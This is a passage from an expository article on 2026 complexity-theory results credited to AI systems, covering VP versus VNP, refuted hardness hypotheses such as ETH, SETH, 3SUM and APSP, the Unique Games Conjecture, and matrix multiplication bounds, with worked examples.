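Williams supplied a fast enough algorithm for ACC circuits, which have a fixed number of layers and may include gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by some fixed number. This algorithm implies that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC circuits. The proof avoids the relativization and algebrization barriers because the algorithm exploits how ACC circuits are built, and it avoids the natural proofs barrier because it ends in diagonalization. The superlinear circuit bound that followed from the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 rests on the same kind of argument.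 However, NEXP problems are much harder than everyday ones, and this approach has not produced comparable bounds for problems in P.

### The permanent and the determinant

Lower bounds for arithmetic circuits advanced much further in November 2026. The determinant and the permanent of an n-by-n matrix are both computed from the same n! products, each of which multiplies one entry from every row, with no two entries in the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, which has determinant 0 and permanent 450.

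The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged, so a program can turn every entry below the diagonal into zero and then multiply the diagonal entries, in O(n³) steps. This method doesn't work for the permanent, because the same row operation can change its value. If the matrix uses 1s and 0s to record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing this number is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

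Valiant also defined arithmetic counterparts of P and NP. VP contains the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits can compute. A family is in VNP if it can be formed by taking a family in VP, substituting every combination of 0s and 1s for some of its variables, and adding up the results. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is one of the hardest families in VNP, so VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many researchers expected the VP versus VNP question to be resolved before P versus NP because the variables can take many more values than 0 and 1, which makes more mathematical tools available.

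On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the permanent has no such circuits, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. The best earlier bound was of order n² log n, only a factor of log n more than the number of entries in the matrix. Aaronson reports that Anthropic's bound is 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) and that OpenAI's is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, but only when n is very large. If the constant hidden by the Ω is one, Anthropic's bound exceeds n³ once n passes 134 million, and n^10 once n passes 2^1000.

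The bounds don't hold in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. Separating VP from VNP in those systems requires a different polynomial.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Lean version of the claimed proof has 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines. Lean checked that every step follows from the axioms and the definitions in those files. It can't check whether a definition, such as that of an arithmetic circuit, matches what mathematicians mean by the term, so people have to read the definitions and the final statement.

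### How the proofs get past the obstacles

In Computational Complexity, Fortnow outlines Anthropic's argument. The argument divides the problem into two cases by adapting Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory for comparing algebraic objects by combining very many copies of them. It then handles one case with a measure of matrix rank and the other with diagonalization. Aaronson gathers from a first reading that both companies' proofs compress the computation in some elaborate way and then diagonalize. He thinks diagonalization is probably what lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. He suspects they also get past an arithmetic version of relativization, but couldn't yet explain how.

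Neither proof relies on geometric complexity theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in order to separate the permanent from the determinant through their symmetries. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thinks the proofs go far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

The element distinctness bound may also rely partly on diagonalization. Go Check Yourself traces the bound's exponent η to a theorem named "Diagonal.hard_of_resists", whose proof by contradiction explains why η has no known value. According to Faisal, Or Zamir finds the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and says researchers don't yet understand how the model arrived at the bound.

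### Why P versus NP is still open

*What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (Naru News, 2026) points out that an arithmetic circuit has to produce the correct formula for all numbers. An ordinary program only has to handle strings of bits, and it can manipulate them in any way. For example, the permanent and determinant of a matrix of whole numbers are either both even or both odd, so a program can quickly find the last binary digit of the permanent by computing the determinant. Nobody has proved that a program can't find the other digits quickly by some cleverer method.

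Fortnow supports his warning that arithmetic circuits are weak by comparing them with Boolean circuits. Deciding whether a simple two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. The corresponding question for a circuit in VP is whether its polynomial is nonzero anywhere, which can be answered with high probability by evaluating the polynomial at a few random points. VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply its closest Boolean counterpart, that shallow polynomial-size circuits can't count the solutions to NP problems. That counterpart is itself weaker than the statement that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits.

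Gil suggests that P = NP would require a fast way to compute permanents from their bits, but nobody has shown this. P = NP would make it easy to decide whether a solution exists, yet it might not make it easy to count the solutions.

### Whether a missing proof points to a faster algorithm

The lack of a proof that a problem needs n² steps is some evidence that a faster algorithm exists, but the evidence is weak if nearly all true lower bounds go unproved. Let q be the fraction of true lower bounds that are unproved. If a faster algorithm exists, there can be no proof, and if none exists, a proof is missing with probability q. Someone who began with even odds should therefore put the probability of a faster algorithm at 1/(1 + q). That is 67% if q is 0.5, but only 51% if q is 0.95.

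For general Boolean circuits, q, the probability that a true lower bound remains unproven, has been very close to 1. Shannon's counting argument shows that almost all functions need enormous circuits, yet until November 2026 nobody had proved even a superlinear lower bound for a problem in NP. The lack of proofs was therefore almost no evidence that faster algorithms exist.

Relativization and algebrization help explain why q is so high, and they apply whether or not faster algorithms exist. Both block certain proofs of P = NP and of P ≠ NP. The natural proofs barrier depends more on which algorithms exist, because it requires pseudorandom functions, which couldn't exist if P equalled NP. But they could exist whether or not a particular problem in P, such as multiplying matrices, has a faster algorithm.

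Between September and the end of November 2026, researchers disproved the conjecture that 3SUM needs essentially n² steps and proved that the permanent needs arithmetic circuits of more than polynomial size. That autumn they also proved that ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, is greater than 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected a proof that ω > 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP.

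Useful problems have structure that a random function lacks, so Shannon's count, which shows that most functions are hard, doesn't show that a useful problem is probably hard. The determinant, for example, is a sum of n! products but takes only O(n³) steps to compute. If AI systems become good at proving true lower bounds, q will fall, and a long, unsuccessful search for a proof will become real evidence that a faster algorithm exists.

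## Hardness hypotheses used in place of proofs, and those refuted in 2026

When researchers can't prove a lower bound, they often prove one that depends on a hypothesis. They assume that no algorithm solves some well-studied problem faster than a stated rate, and show that a fast algorithm for another problem would yield one that does. In September and October 2026, AI systems refuted four of the most widely used hypotheses of this kind and proved a fifth.

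### How a conditional lower bound works

Reductions between NP-complete problems preserve the difference between polynomial and larger running times, but they often lose more precise information. For example, a reduction that squares the input size weakens a lower bound of 2^n steps to about 2^√n. Beame (2024) points out in *CSE 599I Course Notes* that the best algorithms for NP-complete problems barely improve on brute force. If that reflects the problems' true difficulty, researchers need a different kind of reduction.

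Fine-grained reductions track the exponents in running times. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) defines problem A as reducing to problem B, with respect to running times a(n) and b(n), if any algorithm for B that takes O(b(n)^(1−ε)) steps, for some ε > 0, yields an algorithm for A that takes O(a(n)^(1−δ)) steps, for some δ > 0.

A standard example reduces k-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most k variables or negated variables, to the orthogonal vectors problem. The input to that problem is two lists of N vectors of 0s and 1s, and the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons.

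The conversion splits a formula's n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one position per clause, containing 0 if the half-assignment satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't. One half-assignment from each half together satisfy the formula exactly when no position has a 1 in both vectors.

Suppose a formula has the clauses "x₁ or x₃", "not x₁ or x₂ or not x₄" and "not x₂ or x₄", and each vector has a 1 for every clause its partial assignment leaves unsatisfied. Setting x₁ true and x₂ false satisfies the first and third clauses, which gives 010. Setting x₃ and x₄ both false satisfies only the second, which gives 101. These vectors have no 1 in the same position, so the combined assignment makes the formula true. Setting x₃ and x₄ both true gives 010 instead. Both vectors then have a 1 in the middle position, so the combined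 assignment fails the second clause.

Each list has N = 2^(n/2) vectors, so N² is 2^n, the number of possible assignments. With 40 variables, each list has 1,048,576 vectors and there are about 1.1 trillion pairs. An algorithm for orthogonal vectors that took N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, or 275 billion for 40 variables. So if k-SAT needs close to 2^n steps when k is large, orthogonal vectors needs close to N². The full argument first uses sparsification to replace the formula with a collection of formulas that have only O(n) clauses each, which keeps the vectors short.

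Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, argues that a lower bound that rests on a hardness hypothesis is useful even to someone who doubts the hypothesis, because it shows that the difficulty isn't specific to the problem at hand and that researchers would do better to attack the hypothesis directly.

### The hypotheses and what depended on them

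The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points of a network. The textbook algorithm takes O(n³) steps for n points. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The O(n²) algorithm sorts the numbers and then, for each one, moves one marker up from the smallest number and another down from the largest to find two others that bring the sum to zero. Decades of research had improved both running times only by factors that grow more slowly than any positive power of n.

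| Hypothesis | Statement | A result that depended on it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | For some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps | No algorithm finds k mutually linked points among n in f(k)·n^o(k) steps, for any computable function f | False |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps | Orthogonal vectors needs N^(2−o(1)) steps | False |
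| 3SUM hypothesis | 3SUM needs n^(2−o(1)) steps | Deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on one line needs n^(2−o(1)) steps | False |
| APSP hypothesis | APSP needs n^(3−o(1)) steps | Finding the second-shortest route between two points of a directed network needs n^(3−o(1)) steps | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Certain simple systems of constraints are NP-hard to solve even approximately | No polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a vertex cover less than twice the smallest size by a fixed margin, unless P = NP | True |

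### The algorithm that refuted ETH and SETH

The 3-SAT algorithm that OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 also solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic's algorithm works differently but has the same bound. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

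As a fraction of n, the exponent falls very slowly. If the hidden constant were one and the logarithms were natural, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and 0.63n for a trillion. For comparison, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) cites a 1985 branching algorithm that takes about 1.618^n, or 2^(0.69n), steps.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method used in the main part of OpenAI's paper. The method counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, which also determines whether any exist. For each assignment, a clause scores 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of these scores is 1 if every clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise, so adding the products for all assignments gives the count.

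Counting a formula's solutions takes much less computation if the variables fall into separate groups. If 100 variables split into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, a program can count each group's solutions separately and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split this way, because their clauses link every part to every other.

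OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by altering the formula by an adjustable amount T, with T = 0 giving the original formula. As T changes, a blend of variables replaces a single variable in some clauses, and at certain values of T these replacements remove many of the links between groups. The total (the sum of the products) is a polynomial in T, and a few points on a polynomial's curve determine the rest of it. The algorithm therefore calculates the total at values of T where the formula is easy to split, then uses those results to work out the total at T = 0.

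Dias and Lima illustrate this with the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Replacing x₂ with (1−T)·x₂ + T·x₃ in the second clause only changes the total to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause is "x₃ or x₃", so the formula splits into a group with three solutions and a group with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the line of slope −2 back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives the original total of 5.

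In a large formula, no value of T removes every link, so the algorithm also lets clauses use a few totals from other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true. It then treats the groups as independent for each possible combination of these totals. It also needs slopes and higher rates of change, which reduce the number of values of T it must examine. These rates take a lot of computation because the formula splits exactly only at the chosen values, not at values right next to them.

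The amount of computation depends on the size of the groups, the number of combinations of totals and the number of rates of change, and reducing one tends to increase another. OpenAI's construction limits all three by using about √(log n)/(log log n)² groups. If we ignore constant factors, that expression is only about 0.5 when n is a million and doesn't reach 2 until n has roughly 25,000 digits.

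This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the one OpenAI announced. The announced bound comes from an appendix, which treats the formula as a tensor network. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) describes the conversion, in which every edge of the network carries a bit. A vertex for each variable contributes 1 if all its edges carry the same bit and 0 otherwise, while other vertices check the clauses. The product of these contributions, summed over all assignments of bits to the edges, is again the number of solutions. The algorithm computes this sum by combining small tables along the network.

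Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes Anthropic's algorithm as a sum over K tables in which every two tables share a string of bits. The algorithm rewrites the condition that two tables agree on their shared bits as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes less computation. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each level of this recursion squares K and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√(log K), which explains the square root in the final bound.

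Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a running time that still refutes ETH. Anthropic's paper also has a Lean statement. According to *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026), its theorem concerns a single multi-stack Turing machine and a single constant that both work for every k.

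Shorter proofs soon followed. Shiva Kintali simplified OpenAI's argument to show that for every fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial. This refutes ETH, although *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that a separate algorithm for each ε doesn't automatically give a single algorithm that is faster than all of them. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof in November. They credit themselves with its main ideas and say they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

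### How large the input has to be

Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 variables and clauses applies to the version of OpenAI's algorithm in the appendix. The version in the main text tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Above these thresholds, the algorithm can stop trying every assignment but may still be slower than exhaustive search. Dias and Lima traced the constants in the appendix and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proven running time is better than 2^n only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

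Anthropic's method needs smaller inputs, but they are still impossibly large. Majdoddin calculated the input size at which the method's proven bound beats the best known algorithms for counting solutions. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the original method needs about 2^33858 clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lower this to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, the improved method still needs an estimated 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

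Using a simplified cost model, Majdoddin proved that algorithms with the same kind of recursion can't gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. This shows that a usable successor would need a new idea, because better constants can't make this approach practical. The result doesn't apply to every possible algorithm, or even to OpenAI's.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Three weeks before the ETH announcement, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published algorithms that solve 3SUM in O(n^1.9992) steps and APSP in O(n^2.9995) on integers of polynomial size. Anthropic's model Claude found the original algorithm. The two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean.

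The algorithms use reductions that researchers had published as evidence of hardness. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to searching a network for a triangle whose three link weights add up to zero. Further reductions remove the weights and leave the problem of counting the items that certain pairs of sets have in common, given two lists of N sets drawn from the same D items.

In the case that matters, at most N²/√D of the N² pairs need answers. Checking these pairs one at a time takes N²√D steps, because each check involves D items. Fast matrix multiplication can count the common items for every pair in N^(2+o(1)) steps if D is a small enough power of N, but most of those counts aren't needed. The new algorithm takes O(N²/D^0.063) steps, fewer than it takes to write down all N² answers.

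If D is 100, for example, the problem requires answers for one pair in ten. If we ignore constant factors and the o(1), checking those pairs separately takes 10N² steps, computing every answer takes N², and the new algorithm takes about 0.75N². The stated bound holds only when N is at least D^18, which here is 10^36.

The gain comes from skipping unnecessary parts of an old matrix multiplication method. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage published an identity that uses ten multiplications to compute two small matrix products at once. Don Coppersmith applied it repeatedly, which produces a tree of calculations whose branches end in single multiplications. The new algorithm follows a branch only if a wanted answer depends on it.

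Each answer depends on many branches, but the proof shows that each has only one end branch to itself and shares all its others with many other answers. The wanted answers therefore need relatively few branches in total. The additions that prepare the multiplications involve only one of the two matrices at a time, so the algorithm can reuse them across many blocks. The two researchers had previously tried similar ideas with other identities, without success.

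These improvements are also far from practical. If the constant factors were equal, the n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM would be only about 1.6% fewer than n² when n is a billion. The running time would halve only when n reached 2^1250, or 2^2000 for APSP. The constants are in fact enormous, although Alman and Vassilevska Williams expect that better exponents are possible.

Earlier lower bounds in restricted models had appeared to support the hypotheses. 3SUM needs on the order of n² steps if each comparison can involve only three of the input numbers. But if each comparison can involve six, O(n log² n) comparisons are enough. The three-number bound doesn't apply to the new algorithm, because it removes the weights and then multiplies matrices of whole numbers, which that model doesn't allow.

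Claude's algorithm sped up many other problems at once because they reduce to 3SUM or APSP. They include finding the second-shortest route, finding the minimum total weight of the edits that turn one tree into another, and some versions of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Marx's advice was right for these problems, since trying to refute the hypothesis produced faster algorithms that decades of work on the separate problems had not.

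The faster algorithm for 3SUM does not speed up a problem if the only known reduction is from 3SUM to that problem. An example is deciding whether three of n points lie on a line. If all the points are on three given horizontal lines, and the line through the three points must not be horizontal, the problem is equivalent to 3SUM and now has a faster algorithm. For points anywhere in the plane, researchers know only that a faster algorithm would speed up 3SUM, so refuting the 3SUM hypothesis removes the evidence of hardness without supplying an algorithm.

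Alman and Vassilevska Williams pointed out that SETH differed from the hypotheses they had refuted. For 3SUM and APSP, researchers knew of fast algorithms in more powerful models of computation, and of proofs of a "no" answer that take much less time to check than the problem takes to solve. Nobody knew of comparable results for satisfiability with clauses of any length. This suggested that refuting SETH might require other techniques, which OpenAI and Anthropic found later that month. The lack of such results was therefore weak evidence that SETH was true.

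### The Unique Games Conjecture

The result for unique games went in the opposite direction. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, an algorithm can easily find one by choosing a value for one variable, letting the constraints determine the values of the variables linked to it, and trying another starting value if this leads to a contradiction.

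Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that even a small number of violated constraints makes the problem hard. For any small positive ε and δ, and with enough possible values, he conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints from games where no assignment satisfies more than a share δ. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof dated 23 September 2026, with a Lean version. The proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem in polynomial time, mapping satisfiable formulas to games of the first kind and all other formulas to games of the second.

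Vertex cover shows why this matters for finding better algorithms. A vertex cover is a set of points that touches every link of a network, and the aim is to find the smallest one. A simple method repeatedly picks an untouched link and adds both its ends to the set. Any cover must contain at least one end of each link picked, so the result is at most twice the smallest size. The conjecture implied that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two, such as 1.99, is NP-hard. OpenAI also proved this directly, without using unique games.

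It also gave a direct proof for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two sets with as many links as possible between them. A 1995 algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof shows that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard.

These limits still assume P ≠ NP but no longer need a separate conjecture. The refutation of ETH doesn't weaken them, because the new 3-SAT algorithms take more than polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can improve on the worst-case guarantee of these methods by a fixed amount for general networks.

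### Bounds that lost their support

A conditional lower bound can be true even if its hypothesis is false. Whether the ETH refutation gives a faster algorithm for a problem depends on how many variables it takes to write that problem as a 3-SAT formula. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set (finding a large set of points with no links between them) among the problems that get faster algorithms. A formula for either needs only about one variable per point.

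Problems that require a connected solution are harder to express as a formula. A natural formula records which point each chosen point connects to, which takes on the order of n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of roughly n·√(log n)·log log n. This is larger than n, so the algorithm is slower than trying all 2^n sets of points.

The Travelling Salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of n cities, has the same difficulty. The cities after the first can be visited in (n − 1)! orders, so identifying one takes on the order of n log n bits. Fortnow therefore concludes that the 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for Travelling Salesman, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps. He says the same of Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The OpenAI collection lists a Subset Sum algorithm that takes O(2^(0.49n))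 steps, slightly better than the roughly 2^(n/2) that Fortnow quotes, but this result is separate from the 3-SAT algorithm.

Sometimes a new reduction can turn a faster algorithm for 3-SAT into a faster algorithm for another problem. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing k links can split a network into separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. For more than a decade, the fastest algorithm took about 1.62^k steps, plus a polynomial in the size of the network, and ETH implied that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Refuting ETH didn't immediately give a faster algorithm, because using the 3-SAT speedup required expressing the problem as a formula of size proportional to k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) found a new way to transfer the speedup and showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than k.

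Many other bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of L.

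Brunner and colleagues show how to convert lower bounds based on ETH into bounds based on the older Satisfiability Hypothesis. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size about s^b, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out algorithms that take 2^O(L^(1/b−ε)) steps on instances of size L. For example, b is 2 for the problem of finding a tour that visits every point once in a network drawn without crossing links, because the reduction squares the size of the input. ETH ruled out 2^o(√n) steps for a network of n points, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49). If the constants are one, the exponent for a million points falls from 1,000 to about 870.

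Replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis weakens a bound more when the bound has a logarithmic factor in its exponent. Suppose a network has k rows of k points, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are linked. Trying every choice takes k^k, or 2^(k log k), combinations, and ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce the exponent by more than a constant factor. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only algorithms that take 2^O(k^(1−ε)) steps, so one that takes 2^k steps is again conceivable. No known way of writing this problem as a formula lets the new 3-SAT algorithms solve it that fast.

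The refutation of SETH also removed the conditional lower bound for orthogonal vectors that relied on it. It didn't give a faster algorithm for the problem, because the reduction goes from k-SAT to orthogonal vectors and not back. Brunner and colleagues note that another hypothesis is still open, which says that satisfiability with clauses of unlimited length can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. If this hypothesis is true, no algorithm for orthogonal vectors takes N^(2−ε) steps times a polynomial in the length of the vectors, because the reduction that splits the variables in half works for clauses of any length.

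## Multiplying matrices and integers, and the Fourier transform

Lower bounds for matrix multiplication no longer have to rely on a hardness hypothesis. OpenAI's proofs of October and November 2026 established that the exponent ω is exactly 9/4 for arithmetic circuits. Standard software still uses on the order of n³ steps, and these results leave a lot of room for better algorithms at the sizes people work with.

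### Strassen's seven products

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices computes each entry of the product from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. Each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, for a total of n³, or eight for 2-by-2 matrices. Strassen's 1969 method uses seven for the 2-by-2 case. The table shows his formulas used to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

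| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| M₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| M₃ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| M₄ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| M₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| M₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| M₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −2 × 15 = −30 |

The top row of the answer is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ = 19 and M₃ + M₅ = 22. The bottom row is M₂ + M₄ = 43 and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆ = 50.

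This takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they also work when the entries are matrices. As *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* explains, a program can therefore split large matrices into four blocks each, multiply the blocks with seven products, and compute each of those products the same way. Doubling n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, which gives n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The extra additions don't change the exponent, because adding two blocks takes a number of steps proportional to their number of entries.

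For n = 1,024, Strassen's method takes 7¹⁰, or 282 million, multiplications if it splits the matrices all the way down to single numbers, compared with 1.07 billion for the schoolbook method. If we count additions too, the totals are 1.97 billion and 2.15 billion, a saving of only 8%. If the program instead stops splitting at 16-by-16 blocks and multiplies those by the schoolbook method, the total falls to about 1.11 billion.

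### From 2.807 to 9/4

Any formula of this kind that multiplies m-by-m matrices with r products gives an exponent of log r / log m. Later researchers looked for formulas for larger matrices that would give smaller exponents. The right-hand column below shows what each exponent would mean for n = 10,000 if constant factors were one. The actual constants are far larger for every method after Strassen's.

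| Year | Found by | Upper bound on ω | n^ω for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Schoolbook method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 3.2 billion |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and colleagues | 2.371339 | 3.06 billion |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind | 2.371177 | 3.05 billion |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 1.08 billion |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1 billion |

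Between 1990 and August 2026, the right-hand figure fell by only about 4%. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), François Le Gall of Nagoya University called the gains since 1987 small and extremely difficult to obtain. Even so, many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 bound is 13 pages long. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it shows that the exponent is achievable but does not construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned the proof into an explicit algorithm.

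Both proofs rely on the fact that polynomials can be multiplied using few multiplications of numbers. If two polynomials have a and b coefficients, the schoolbook method takes ab multiplications, but their product has only a + b − 1 coefficients. A program can therefore evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values in pairs, and work out the product from the results. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, that means 199 multiplications instead of 10,000, apart from multiplications by fixed constants. If one polynomial has one coefficient, the task is to multiply a list by a number, which is the simplest kind of matrix product. Pass starts from many of these simple products and packs them into fewer products of longer polynomials.

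Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A in z by six others, P₁ to P₆, all with two coefficients. Pass can do this with five multiplications. He multiplies A by P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to P₅ − zP₆. He then multiplies the five results by 1, z, z², z³ and z⁴ and adds them up. Everything cancels except AP₁ − z⁵AP₆. The coefficients of AP₁ occupy positions 0 to 2 and those of AP₆ occupy positions 5 to 7, so he can read both off. He already has AP₁ − zAP₂, so AP₁ gives him AP₂, which gives him AP₃, and so on.

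Positions 3 and 4 are still empty, and Pass uses them for part of a seventh product, AQ, where Q has three coefficients. Before multiplying by A, he adds one coefficient of Q, multiplied by z² and a symbol ε, to each of the first three combined polynomials. This adds εz²AQ to the final sum, and the two middle coefficients of AQ land in positions 3 and 4, multiplied by ε. Dividing by ε recovers them. The other coefficients of AQ overlap with AP₁ and AP₆, but they also have a factor of ε, which Pass treats as vanishingly small, so he drops them. A standard technique later removes ε from the algorithm without affecting the exponent.

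Five multiplications now produce seven results, but each combined polynomial has three coefficients instead of two. This trade-off improves for longer polynomials. With L coefficients and c = 3L multiplications, the number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c and the number of coefficients by a factor of 1 + 3/c.

To multiply these gains together, Pass uses polynomials in 6d variables and arranges the savings so that they shrink the matrices' rows, columns and inner dimension equally. One round divides each matrix dimension by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and lengthens the polynomials by about 1 + 3/c in every variable. Multiplying the long polynomials at the end takes time proportional to their length in each of the 6d variables. So when n grows by a factor of (1 + 2/c)^(4d), the time grows by a factor of (1 + 3/c)^(6d). For large c, these factors are close to e^(8d/c) and e^(18d/c), so the exponent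 is 18/8, or 9/4. The remaining factors become negligible when d is large.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) improves on Strassen's exponent even with a small case. Multiplying a polynomial with two coefficients by one with four takes five multiplications, and the paper uses this to reach an exponent of 3·log 5/log 6, or about 2.695. It also proves that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4.

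OpenAI proved its October bound only for complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues extended it to every number system in which division works, and so did *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026). *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) notes that the bound also holds for circuits whose constants are all whole numbers. The method is still impractical. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous.

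The same ideas determine the exponent for some long, thin matrices. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n × √n matrix by a √n × n matrix can be done in n² steps, up to arbitrarily small powers of n. No algorithm can have a lower exponent, because the output has n² entries. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method uses 10 billion multiplications to multiply a 10,000 × 100 matrix by a 100 × 10,000 matrix, and the output has 100 million entries.

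### The matching lower bound

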